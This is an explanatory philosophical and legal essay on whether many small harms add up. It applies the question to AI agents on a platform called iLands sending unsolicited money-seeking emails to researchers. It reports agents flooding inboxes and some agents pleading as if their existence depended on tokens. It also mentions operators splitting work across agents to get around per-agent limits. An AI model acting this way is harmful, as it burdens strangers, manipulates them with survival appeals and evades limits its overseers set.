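In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* addresses repeated behaviour by forbidding a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress. When there is one victim, a course of conduct must involve at least two occasions, and two can be enough. In one case on BAILII, a free archive of case law, magistrates found a course of conduct in two incidents nearly three months apart. A man had thrown a beaker of water over his wife, and later chased her through the house, swearing.

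Two irritating acts don't automatically count, because the conduct also has to be bad enough. *Crossing the Line* (Keen, 2009) quotes an earlier case's test of whether the conduct has crossed the line from "the regrettable" to "the unacceptable".

Acts that would hardly be worth a complaint on their own, such as a call from a bank, can amount to harassment if there are enough of them. Housing Rights' *Customer awarded damages for harassment by their bank* reports that a bank made or attempted 547 calls to one customer between December 2007 and January 2009, about 40 a month. According to the New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £7,500, which comes to less than £14 a call.

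Automation isn't an excuse either. British Gas sent Lisa Ferguson bills and threats for months after she had switched to another supplier, even after its own staff had told her that the matter was settled. According to Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment*, the company asked the Court of Appeal to throw out her claim, arguing partly that a computer had generated the letters. Lord Justice Jacob replied that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". The court let the claim go ahead, and British Gas settled. By the same reasoning, an operator could hardly escape responsibility by pointing out that an AI agent wrote the messages.

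The United States Code's *Domestic Violence and Stalking* (2024) also sets the minimum at two, defining a course of conduct as "2 or more acts, evidencing a continuity of purpose". But the stalking offence requires an intention to harass, intimidate, injure or kill, or to place someone under surveillance for one of those purposes. The conduct must also cause fear of death or serious injury, or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. An operator who only wanted to sell something would lack the required intention, however many emails their agent sent.

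The ordinary two-occasion rule applies to repeated messages from one sender to one recipient. But the harm to a recipient depends on the total from all senders, which can be 40, as it may have been for Jeff Sebo, even if each sender wrote only once. An operator who tells an agent never to contact the same person twice is being considerate, but the instruction also keeps the agent below the rule's threshold with every recipient.

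English law can sometimes combine different people's acts. Anyone who gets others to act is also responsible for what they do, so a person who persuaded 40 people to send one abusive message each would be responsible for 40 occasions. This rule applies to an organiser, but PawLogic's review found no human coordination behind the iLands emails. A court might treat the platform as the company's system, as in the British Gas case, although British Gas was sending letters in its own name.

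Human *pile-ons*, in which many individuals send harassing messages to the same victim, do not always have an organiser either. The Law Commission gives the example of Jess Phillips, a member of parliament, who received messages from hundreds of people along the lines of "I would not rape you". It decided against proposing a specific offence for pile-ons, partly because they can involve thousands of messages a minute, which would be very difficult to police. Instead, it recommended a general offence of sending a message likely to cause serious distress, with the intention of causing it and without a reasonable excuse. Courts would have to consider the context, so a person who knowingly joined a pile-on could commit the offence with one message. This resembles Sanchez's argument, but it covers only people who mean to do harm. It would not cover 40 users who each wanted to make a sale and did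 not know about the others.

In 2005, Parliament added a rule to the 1997 Act for conduct towards several people. Contacting each of two or more people once is enough if the sender intends to persuade somebody to do something they have no obligation to do, or not to do something they are entitled to do. Asking strangers for money seems to fit the first kind of intent. But the conduct must still harass the people contacted, and a polite offer to check an article for $20 neither alarms nor distresses anyone, so an agent could send it once to each of a million people without harassing any of them.

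## One small harm to each of many people

Suppose an AI agent sends a polite offer to ten million strangers, and each spends three seconds deleting it. Together they lose 30 million seconds, or 347 days, but no single person loses enough to have much to complain about. Does the total give anyone a reason to object?

How bad it is to do a small harm to each of many people depends on whether it makes sense to add up harms to different people. Most people think it does when the harms are equal, since they would rescue five strangers rather than one. Yet many of them also think that preventing headaches, however many, could never be worth a life. Holding both beliefs consistently is surprisingly difficult, and philosophers have argued about it for nearly fifty years.

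### Worse for whom?

Much of the debate began with a case in *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977). Someone has enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. All six are strangers and will die without it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

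The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. An outcome is better or worse *for* somebody. If the drug belonged to David and someone told him that five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?"
2. A person's loss matters because of what it means to that person.
3. Nobody suffers the combined loss of the five. Each of them would lose a life, which is what David would lose.
4. So we should compare David's loss with the loss of each other person, one at a time, and it makes no difference how many others there are.

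Taurek applies this to small harms too. Suppose you could spare each of many strangers a minor pain by accepting a considerable one yourself. None of them could reasonably ask you to do it for their own sake, and Taurek thinks it would be contemptible to ask because there are so many of them. In his view, a thousand people with minor headaches do not add up to one person with a migraine. By the same reasoning, if ten million people each lose three seconds, the total is most of a year, but no one has lost that much time.

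Taurek thinks numbers matter when the choice is between objects. If he could rescue either five objects or one from a fire, all equally valuable, he would rescue the five, because together they are worth more to him. He thinks people are different because what happens to them matters to *them*.

### Fifty headaches

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) disputes most of this. David may keep his own drug, but only because the life at stake is his. It doesn't follow that a bystander with nothing to lose may let the five die. Taurek seems to assume that we may refuse to bear a minor pain even when bearing it would relieve a stranger's agony. If bystanders had the same permissions as the people involved, they could also choose to relieve one stranger's minor pain instead of another's agony, which is hard to believe.

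Parfit's reply about sums is simpler. Someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one, and may reasonably think the fifty are worse than a single migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty. Nobody feels the total, but neither does one person whose headaches come on fifty different days. Anyone who thinks suffering adds up only if one person feels all of it should explain why that person needn't feel it all at once.

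Saving the larger number, on this view, treats people as equals: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

This still leaves open whether many small harms can outweigh a large one. Parfit considers several ways to deny that they can. We might give priority to whoever would be worst off. We might say that pains below some threshold have no moral importance, so adding them up is like adding zeroes. Or we might accept that a million headaches are a worse outcome than one person's agony, but still hold that the person in agony has the more urgent claim. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) describes his later answer, which was to keep adding but give extra weight to the well-being of people who are worse off.

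The three seconds lost to an unwanted email must count for something, however trivial they seem, because someone who loses three seconds 10,000 times loses more than eight hours. A threshold that gives such small losses no weight is therefore mistaken. Giving extra weight to the worse off changes little here, since deleting an email leaves hardly anyone badly off. The distinction between urgency and badness is more useful, because someone can agree that the 347 days are a bad outcome and still ask whether anybody has a claim urgent enough to justify it.

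### The transmitter room and the speed limit

The best-known case against adding up small harms comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, somebody has to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If ten million people are watching, they will lose a combined 285 years of viewing. Hardly anyone thinks Jones should have to wait.

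Scanlon explains this with a theory called contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People may object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to a principle that would leave him in agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes and can't strengthen that objection by pointing to the other viewers.

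Scanlon nevertheless thinks that we should save five people rather than one. One life on each side balances the other, and if we then tossed a coin, the remaining four people would make no difference to the decision.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many of the principles contractualists use instead of aggregation are aggregation under a different name, and that the others work only in a handful of odd cases. An accident in a transmitter room is surely one of these cases, but sending email is not. Scanlon has also had more general doubts about contractualism. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still finds it appealing that we should be able to justify our actions to others, but says that building a specific moral theory on this idea may well have been a mistake.

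Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts the conclusion that Scanlon wanted to avoid. The argument has four steps:

1. Some number of severe mutilations would be worse than one death.
2. The same is true further down the scale. Enough mild ankle sprains would be worse than one broken ankle, and enough mild headaches would be worse than one sprain.
3. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
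4. So some number of mild headaches would be worse than one death.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step in the chain fails. They could hold that one death is worse than any number of mutilations, but then they would have to prefer the mutilation of everyone in the universe to a single death. Rejecting a step lower down, between milder harms, seems even less plausible. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, must also accept, as Norcross does, that it could be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent enough headaches.

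Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the US would very probably save many lives a year, but few people think the country is obliged to adopt one. Norcross considers eight possible differences between this case and the headaches, and rejects all of them. One is that drivers choose the risk and benefit from higher speeds. Norcross replies that some victims are children who had no choice, or people who never go near a car and die from the extra pollution.

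That is true of some victims. But most people who bear the risk also get somewhere faster, and they could reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of death in exchange for saving many hours of their own time. For them, the speed limit is a trade-off within one life. It is therefore weaker evidence than Norcross suggests for the claim that people are willing to add up conveniences across different lives.

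### Claims that are close enough

Many philosophers want to save the five without accepting that headaches can outweigh a life. Frances Kamm outlined a way to do this, called limited aggregation. It allows us to add up smaller claims against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in size. In one of Kamm's examples, we can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

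Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. One is that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. The other is that we ought to save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve explains both with the principle that we should set aside every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim against it, add up the remaining claims on each side, and satisfy those on the side with the larger total.

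Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, suggests that a person's claim is too weak to count if we could not sympathise with their desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can probably sympathise with somebody who would rather avoid a lifetime in bed than save a stranger's life, but much less easily with somebody who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

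This blocks Norcross's conclusion, but it can also make every available option worse than some other. Norcross describes a runaway trolley that the driver can send down any of three tracks. On the first it will kill one person, on the second it will break the legs of a million people, and on the third it will give ten billion people a mild headache. Suppose that broken legs are close enough to death to count against it, and that headaches are close enough to broken legs. Under limited aggregation, the driver should then kill one person rather than break a million people's legs, and break the legs rather than cause the headaches, but cause the headaches rather than kill one person.

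Horton (2021) surveys these views, including such cycles and cases in which the choice between two options changes when a third becomes available. Van Gils concludes that no version of the view works with more than two groups of people.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, points out that even with two groups, the theory is unclear about whether the strongest claim overall or the strongest claim in the opposing group should set the standard. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the claim that sets the standard.

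| Claims in each group | Total if the strongest claim in either group sets the standard | Total if the strongest opposing claim sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A has ten claims of 10, B has 150 claims of 1 | A 100, B 150 | A 100, B 150 |
| B gains one claim of 20 | A 100, B 20 | A 100, B 170 |
| A and B each gain one claim of 20 | A 120, B 20 | A 120, B 20 |

If each claim is judged against the strongest claim in either group, somebody in greater need can join group B and make it lose, because the newcomer's claim makes all the small ones too weak to count. Judging each claim against the strongest opposing claim avoids this. But then group B wins at first and loses once both groups gain an identical claim, which is also strange.

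These are serious problems for a general theory of whom to help. They matter less for an ordinary bulk mailing, because it involves only a sender and readers who all lose about the same small amount.

### A year for one or a minute for everyone

Parfit later attacked the idea that one large benefit should always come before any number of tiny ones. The argument appears in an essay called *Justifiability to Each Person*. Take a community of a million people, and a choice between giving one of them an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. Someone who refuses to add up the minutes will choose the year. Now repeat the choice a million times, with a different person in line for the year each time:

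- each person receives the year once, which is 525,600 minutes;
- each person misses an extra minute 999,999 times, which comes to about 1.9 years;
- everyone therefore lives about 329 days less than if the community had always chosen the minutes.

Nobody has to add up different people's minutes to see that this is a bad result, because it is bad in every single life. (The size of the community matters. With fewer than about half a million people, the same series of choices would leave everyone better off.)

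The argument shows that a million such choices would be a mistake. This suggests that a single choice would be too, because each of Parfit's choices has the same effects whatever happens on the other turns, and it is hard to see how the whole series could be wrong if every choice in it is right. The same inference would fail for sleeping pills. They do more damage together than apart, so one can be harmless even though fifty would kill.

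An opponent of aggregation can answer that people have different complaints about a single choice than about the whole series. In a single choice, one person stands to lose a year and nobody else more than a minute, whereas over the whole series everyone stands to lose 329 days. The opponent can therefore reject the series by considering any one person's loss, and still spare the one person the loss of a year when the choice comes up only once.

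The losses in Parfit's example build up because the same people lose a minute on almost every turn. AI agents repeat their acts by design, but the argument applies to them directly only if the losses keep falling on the same people. An agent that emails ten million strangers once each takes three seconds from each of them, so nobody's losses build up. If it emailed the same people every day for ten years, each of them would lose about three hours. Someone who received one email from each of 3,650 different agents would lose just as much.

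The agents also look worse because most readers of unwanted email get nothing for the time they lose, while the operators keep the profit. In Parfit's community, everyone gets a year in return for the lost minutes.

### A sender with little to gain

In the cases that make aggregation look absurd, somebody has a great deal to lose, such as Jones, who is in agony, or Norcross's victim, who would die. Someone who sends ten million advertisements has much less at stake. If a hundred readers each buy something for $25, the sender makes $2,500. If readers value their time at $15 an hour, the three seconds each of them loses are worth 1.25 cents, and the ten million readers together lose $125,000.

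Voorhoeve, who defends limited aggregation, sets small claims aside partly out of respect for the person who has the most at stake. It's hard to see why that respect should protect somebody's $2,500 in sales. People hang up on salespeople all the time, and nobody thinks they have selfishly put a few seconds ahead of something more important. A defender of limited aggregation can therefore add up the seconds and condemn the sender, just as Norcross would.

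However, $2,500 is 200,000 times as much as 1.25 cents, so a strict cut-off based on size alone would exclude the readers' claims after all. But the sender can leave individual readers off the list. Each omission costs the sender a fortieth of a cent in sales, on average, and saves that reader 1.25 cents' worth of time. Each reader therefore has fifty times as much at stake as the sender in whether that reader gets the mailing.

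### A sender who needs an operation

Now suppose that the sender will die thirty years early without a $50,000 operation. The sender raises the money by emailing ten million strangers, and could not have raised it any other way. The readers still lose three seconds each, but the sender now has a very large claim to weigh against theirs. Under limited aggregation, we should ignore the lost seconds, however many emails the sender has to send.

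Someone who adds up everything will probably agree, at least up to a point, because the readers' 347 days are far less than thirty years. Even if a second spent deleting an email were as bad as losing a second of life, which seems much too pessimistic, it would take about 315 million emails for the readers' loss to match the sender's. So two senders can impose the same loss on the same number of people, and perhaps only one of them has acted wrongly.

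The patient's case also shows a limit to comparing the sender with one reader at a time. If the patient sends more than 315 million emails, each one adds less than three seconds, on average, to their expected life, so every reader has more at stake than the patient gains by writing to them. Defenders of limited aggregation who want to protect the patient however many emails are sent have to judge the mailing as a whole. To be consistent, they should judge the advertiser's mailing the same way, and argue that $2,500 is not important enough to exclude everybody else's losses from consideration.

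Some of the iLands agents wrote as if they were in the patient's position. But even if we generously assume that such an agent has interests, running out of tokens only makes it dormant, so it presumably loses much less than someone who dies.

### What Taurek could say about it

The case against the advertiser is hard to make on Taurek's view. No single person loses 347 days, so there is no large loss to weigh against the $2,500. Comparing the sender with one reader at a time doesn't help the case much either, because Taurek allows people to protect a smaller interest of their own over a stranger's larger one.

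But Taurek was writing about whom to help when nobody has a right to the help. If the five took David's own drug from him by force, Taurek says, they would be murderers, even though they outnumber him. Similarly, if readers had a right not to lose even three seconds to an advertiser, every email would be wrong. That seems too strict for one polite email, and it would not explain why sending ten million is worse.

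Taurek also allows numbers to matter in another kind of case, such as when a coastguard captain has to choose between rescuing a large group at the north end of a volcanic island and a small group in the south. He thinks the captain should go north because the people who paid for the ship could all have agreed in advance to a rule of saving the larger group, not because more deaths are worse. None of them knew which group they would be in, and the rule gave each of them the best chance of rescue.

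People with email addresses could agree on a rule in the same way. Suppose ten million of them consider letting everyone send one advertisement to all the others. Even if each person still made $2,500, each would spend 347 days deleting other people's advertisements. They would all reject the rule without having to add anyone else's lost time to their own. Parfit's repeated choices are similar, since each person ends up bearing the losses.

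Taurek warns that this sort of agreement fails if people already know how it would affect them. The few islanders who live in the south would have no reason to think a rule of always sailing north treats them equally. An operator whose agent is already sending emails also knows how the agreement would affect them, and might refuse it. But the southerners want only an equal share in a ship they helped pay for, while the operator wants to take much more of other people's time than they would ever let others take of theirs.

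### Seven dollars from each card

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has dealt with a fraud that took small amounts from a huge number of people. According to the *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), unknown people had been charging strangers' credit and debit cards without permission since at least 2006. They charged more than 1.3 million cards between 20 cents and $10 each, usually once, and took over $10 million in total. The charges came from more than a hundred fake companies with names similar to those of real ones. Cardholders who called the number on their statement found it disconnected or heard a recording asking them to leave a message, and nobody called back.

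Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* gives slightly different totals of 1.35 million cards and $9.5 million, or about $7 a card. It reports that victims contested only about 6% of the charges. The thieves had apparently counted on this, and on the fact that most fraud detection systems ignored charges under $10. The FTC received just over 1,000 complaints, fewer than one for every thousand cards.

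A 20-cent charge is clearly a minor harm, while a $10 charge is close to the upper limit of what counts as one. Theories that only compare the size of people's claims handle this case badly. The thieves gained about $10 million and no victim lost more than $10, so the thieves had by far the largest interest in the outcome. If only the size of claims mattered, limited aggregation would disregard the victims' losses, and a bigger theft would be easier to justify than a smaller one. The charges are wrong because the money belonged to somebody else, which was true from the first 20 cents. Taurek can also accept this explanation.

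The number of victims matters more in deciding how much effort to put into stopping the theft. No federal agency would go to court over a single $7 charge, but the FTC did so over this scheme. A judge froze the assets of sixteen shell companies and ordered them to stop operating until the case was decided, even though the people behind the scheme were still unknown.

Dividing the loss among many people probably made the theft less harmful as well as harder to detect. Losing $10 million would ruin almost anyone, but losing $7 makes very little difference to most people. Even someone who believes in adding up harms should therefore add up how much the losses hurt each victim, and the total may be much less than the harm of one person losing $10 million.

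American consumer law explicitly lets the FTC add up small losses. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. As the FTC told the court, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The thieves' profit does not count as a benefit under this test, so taking more money did not strengthen their defence. Ten million unwanted emails might also amount to a substantial injury, but the FTC would have to show that readers couldn't reasonably have avoided them, and that the hundred people who bought something did not gain more than all the others lost.

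## Many senders who each do almost nothing

The card thieves kept each charge small, but they made all of the charges themselves, so they were plainly responsible for the whole $10 million. Responsibility is much harder to place when the small harms come from different people. Suppose again that Jeff Sebo's 40 emails came from the agents of 40 different users. Each user can then use the no-difference argument, which in full goes as follows:

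1. Whatever the other users do, Sebo will be no worse off if my agent writes to him than if it doesn't.
2. If an act is certain to make nobody worse off, its effects can't make it wrong.
3. So the effects of my agent's email can't make it wrong.

The first premise looks doubtful for email, because the fortieth message takes another 20 seconds to deal with. But philosophers have mostly discussed cases in which the premise is harder to deny, and those cases make it easier to see what else might be wrong with the argument.

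### One bean from each plate

An early example comes from a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they are hungry again but have qualms about another robbery. They notice that nobody can detect the pleasure of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers have again lost their whole lunch.

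Glover answered with a principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm rather than none. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, applies the principle to the second raid, so each bandit is responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch.

An operator whose agent writes once to each of several thousand people is much like a bandit who takes one bean from each of many plates. But each of the 40 users took only one bean from one plate, so each is responsible for a fortieth of the 13 minutes Sebo lost, or about 20 seconds.

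Dividing an outcome into equal shares also gives strange results in other cases. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, none would have a good reason to leave and save somebody else, even though the other four could still save all 25.

### The Harmless Torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim couldn't notice any single turn, but was in severe pain by the end. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

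Parfit thinks the Harmless Torturers are acting just as wrongly as they used to. He argues that an act's effects can make it wrong even if nobody could notice them. Otherwise, no turn of the switch would have been wrong in the Bad Old Days either, and a man who put his victim in severe pain by himself would have done nothing wrong at any point.

Parfit uses a case about thirst to argue that pain can get worse without anyone noticing. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and a thousand wounded men in the desert will share the water equally. A hundred people have already poured theirs in. Each further pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If thirst couldn't become less painful by an unnoticeable amount, it would be as bad with 101 pints as with 100, as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A man who drank a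 full pint would then be no better off than if he had drunk a tenth of one, which is absurd. In one of his last talks, Parfit compared such changes to the hour hand of a clock, which moves too slowly to see.

This allows a simple explanation of what each torturer does wrong: he causes a great deal of suffering, spread thinly over a thousand people. Parfit still prefers to say that each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering. His reason is a further case, in which the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes and a single torturer, acting alone, presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but knows many people who disagree. Those people can still condemn the thousand torturers for what they do as a group.

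Under the appeal to groups, a member acts wrongly only if they know how the group's acts cause suffering and believe that enough others will act too.

It also requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. Parfit proposed the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire, who would have changed nothing by acting differently. But a torturer can use the same test to excuse himself. He can argue that he doesn't belong to the group because the victims would be in just as much pain with 999 torturers as with a thousand. Nefsky raises this objection in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* and reports that Parfit later admitted that his principles left out the acts he wanted them to cover.

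### Looking for the act that tips the balance

Kagan tries to assess such acts individually, without appealing to groups. Consequentialists want to judge each act by the difference it makes, and Kagan argues that in many cases an act that probably makes no difference might make a very large one. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Twenty-four out of 25 customers don't change how many chickens farmers raise and kill, and the twenty-fifth causes an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, which is one chicken on average. Similarly, if one act in 1,000 triggers a harm of 1,000 units, each act has an expected harm of one unit.

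This deals well with cases that have a threshold, because "my act will probably make no difference" is a much weaker claim than the first premise of the no-difference argument. The torture machine is harder because it may have no threshold, though Kagan argues that it must. If we ask the victim "are you in pain?" after every step, the answer will be "no" at the start and "yes" at the end. The answer has to change at some step, and Kagan concludes that the victim must feel a difference there.

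Julia Nefsky disputed this in an article the same year. Spiekermann (2014) explains her reply in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*. The victim can consistently say that a step feels just like the last one and also that it now hurts, so a change in the answer doesn't prove a change in the feeling. Nefsky also gives an example that doesn't involve pain. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a water supply, and a fair division gives each of them about half. Moving a few drops from one to the other never makes a fair division unfair, but moving enough of them does.

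Nefsky's objection leaves Kagan without a proof that every case has a threshold. It doesn't make the torturers innocent, and Nefsky would find it very troubling if nobody could explain why they aren't.

Spiekermann accepts that the victim may never feel a single step, but considers small sets of acts whose combined effect the victim could feel. Suppose nobody can feel one extra press of the button, but everybody can feel two. On this view, pressing it is wrong if someone else who hasn't decided yet might also press it. If 999 torturers have already pressed and nothing can change that, the last torturer does no wrong by pressing.

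The philosopher Mark Budolfson objected to Kagan's argument in another way. He accepted that there is a threshold but denied that people are ever likely to be near it. Hedden quotes his example in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. On average he prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells, but a customer who knows these figures can be almost certain that buying one won't cause him to print any more.

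Budolfson's example shows that the expected harm of an act depends on what the person knows, as well as on the total harm divided by the number of acts. Hedden replies that real shoppers know far less than Richard's customers. They don't know where the thresholds in the chicken trade are, or how many other people will buy chicken this year. Slack in the supply chain moves the thresholds further apart, but it usually also makes the effect of crossing one larger. So the average harm per purchase is a reasonable guide for most shoppers, though it wouldn't be for someone with Richard's sales records.

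### When no step is worse than the last

Hedden doesn't think this saves the standard consequentialist treatment, according to which every such problem has a threshold and, wherever there is one, expected harm gives each person a reason not to act. Hedden argues that both claims are false.

The counterexample to the claim about expected harm involves infinitely many people, who all go to hell if infinitely many of them flip a switch. There is a threshold, but no one person's flip can change the number of flips from finite to infinite. Few people have firm views about what to do in such a case, so the claim's failure here may not matter much.

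The other counterexample is a version of the torture machine in which burning pain alternates with throbbing pain, and each step is slightly more intense than the previous one. Because the two kinds of pain are hard to compare, no step is clearly worse than the one before it, yet the final step is far worse than the first. Someone who flips a switch can therefore be certain that they are not making the outcome worse.

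Hedden defends the verdict by considering a person in a group of a thousand who has no idea how many others will flip their switches. This person thinks any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely. Not flipping then gives an equal chance of every level of pain from 0 to 999, and flipping gives an equal chance of every level from 1 to 1,000. Levels 1 to 999 are equally likely either way, so the only effect of flipping is to replace a one in a thousand chance of almost no pain with a one in a thousand chance of agony.

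This is a good reason not to flip the switch, at least on the theory of choice that Hedden uses. A rival theory allows the flip because flipping is certain not to make things worse. If the person knew exactly how many others would flip, the levels would no longer cancel out, and the theory Hedden uses would also allow the flip.

### Elga's discomfort machine

*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) uses the same cancellation against that argument. In its example, a thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and the number of raised hands sets the level of a machine that causes one victim discomfort. Level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell any level from the next.

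In this case the no-difference argument depends on two assumptions. One is that no level is worse than the level just below it. The other is that an act is permissible if only one person's well-being is at stake and the act is certain to leave that person no worse off. Elga shows that they can't both be true. Suppose someone must choose between two lotteries for the victim, and a random ticket then sets the machine's level.

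| Ticket drawn | Level in the lower lottery | Level in the higher lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 499 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |

Whichever ticket comes up, the higher lottery puts the victim just one level above where the lower one would. If no level is worse than the one below it, the higher lottery is certain to leave the victim no worse off, so choosing it is permissible. And if choosing it is permissible when only the victim's well-being is at stake, the higher lottery can't be worse for the victim. But it obviously is worse, because both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999, and the higher one has a chance of horrible discomfort in place of an equal chance of no discomfort.

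So at least one of the assumptions is false, and the no-difference argument fails. Elga doesn't need to settle which assumption is false, whether the victim could be mistaken about the pain, or who belongs to which group. This makes the objection very hard to escape, but for the same reason it only refutes an argument for raising your hand and doesn't yet give you a reason to keep it down. Elga also sets aside people who admit that their act might make a difference but say that the chance is too small to matter.

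### Forty agents and one inbox

Email is an easier case than the discomfort machine because people notice each message. Every email makes Sebo a little worse off, however many others he gets, so the first premise of the no-difference argument is false. The users can still offer a different defence, that losing 20 seconds is a very small harm, worth about 8 cents at $15 an hour. For a single relevant email, this is often a good defence.

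But it may leave out part of the harm. Suppose a researcher will take down her public email address at some point during the next thousand unwanted emails, and nobody can guess when. Doing so will cost her and the people who would have written to her the equivalent of 100 hours. Each email then has a one in a thousand chance of causing this loss, so its expected cost is six minutes, or $1.50, on top of the 8 cents. An agent with a one in a hundred chance of winning a $25 job gains 25 cents on average. Its email seems worth sending if only the reading time counts, but not if the risk of driving her offline counts too. (If everyone knew that she got ten such emails a month and would put up with hundreds, Budolfson's objection would apply, and the expected cost would fall back to nearly 8 cents.)

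Now suppose the 40 users don't know of one another, and each assumes their agent's email is the only one. None of them meets Parfit's condition of expecting enough others to act. Christopher Kutz, whose theory Nefsky discusses, holds people accountable for what a group does if they intend to do their part in a joint project, but these users have no joint project. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, compares such cases to gentrification. Long-term residents may have to leave when enough wealthier people arrive, but nobody seems to do wrong just by moving to a cheaper area. Similarly, a user who had no reason to expect the other 39 emails has done nothing worse than send one email.

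This excuse stops working once users can foresee the total. Anyone who read the press coverage of iLands in September 2026 could expect that other agents were writing to the same few experts. A user who still lets an agent carry on is in roughly the position of a Harmless Torturer, though the harm is far smaller. Kahn argues that people in this position have two duties when the combined harm is significant. They should hold back if the harm is imminent and holding back could help prevent it. They should also help establish an effective body that can prevent it reliably and fairly, which Kahn considers the better long-term solution. For an iLands user, this might mean telling the agent to leave AI researchers alone and asking PawLogic to set a limit for everyone. Thirteen minutes a week is probably too little to count as significant, but a flood that made an inbox unusable certainly would.

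Finally, suppose that a single operator owns all 40 agents and tells each of them to send Sebo one email. The operator chose between sending no emails and sending 40, so the operator can't defend the emails by saying that each agent made almost no difference because the other 39 would have written anyway. Similarly, someone who controlled every hand in Elga's case would move the machine from level 0 to level 1,000, which the case stipulates is much worse, whatever the truth about the steps in between. Both cases are like the Bad Old Days, when one torturer turned one victim's switch a thousand times.

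Such an operator may have other defences, for example that 40 emails are not very many, or that other people had already made the inbox useless. Somebody who typed all 40 by hand could say the same, so dividing the work among agents adds nothing to these defences. If the operator divided it to get around a limit on each agent, their conduct is worse, because it shows they knew people would object to the total.

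### Who answers for the total?

If the users are independent, none of them controls how many emails Sebo gets, but PawLogic might. Even if PawLogic didn't organise the emails, as its founder said, it decides whether an agent may write to someone another iLands agent has already contacted. That one decision could reduce 40 emails to one, so the company can't say it makes no difference.

PawLogic can do this only for its own agents, and one of JayJay's two emails came from another company's agent. If Sebo's 40 emails had come from 40 platforms, each platform would be in the same position as a single user, because its own limit would have spared him only one email. An outside party, such as his email provider or the kind of shared body Kahn has in mind, would then have to count the emails.

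The company that runs the underlying AI model might serve many of these platforms at once. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), such a company sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model and which account paid for it, but not the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world. The company may not have developed the model either, since some companies host openly released models, and a developer whose model runs on other people's computers has no records at all. So it seems fair to expect the hosting company to act when somebody reports a problem, but much less fair to expect it to notice that 40 of its customers' agents have found the same professor.

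A person can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. Nefsky describes an example from Kutz in which two friends go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching the drinks. The second friend did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology, because they were having the picnic together. A user and a platform that run an agent together are in a similar relationship. The user may owe something for a design that only PawLogic could have changed, and PawLogic may owe something for a pitch that only the user asked for.

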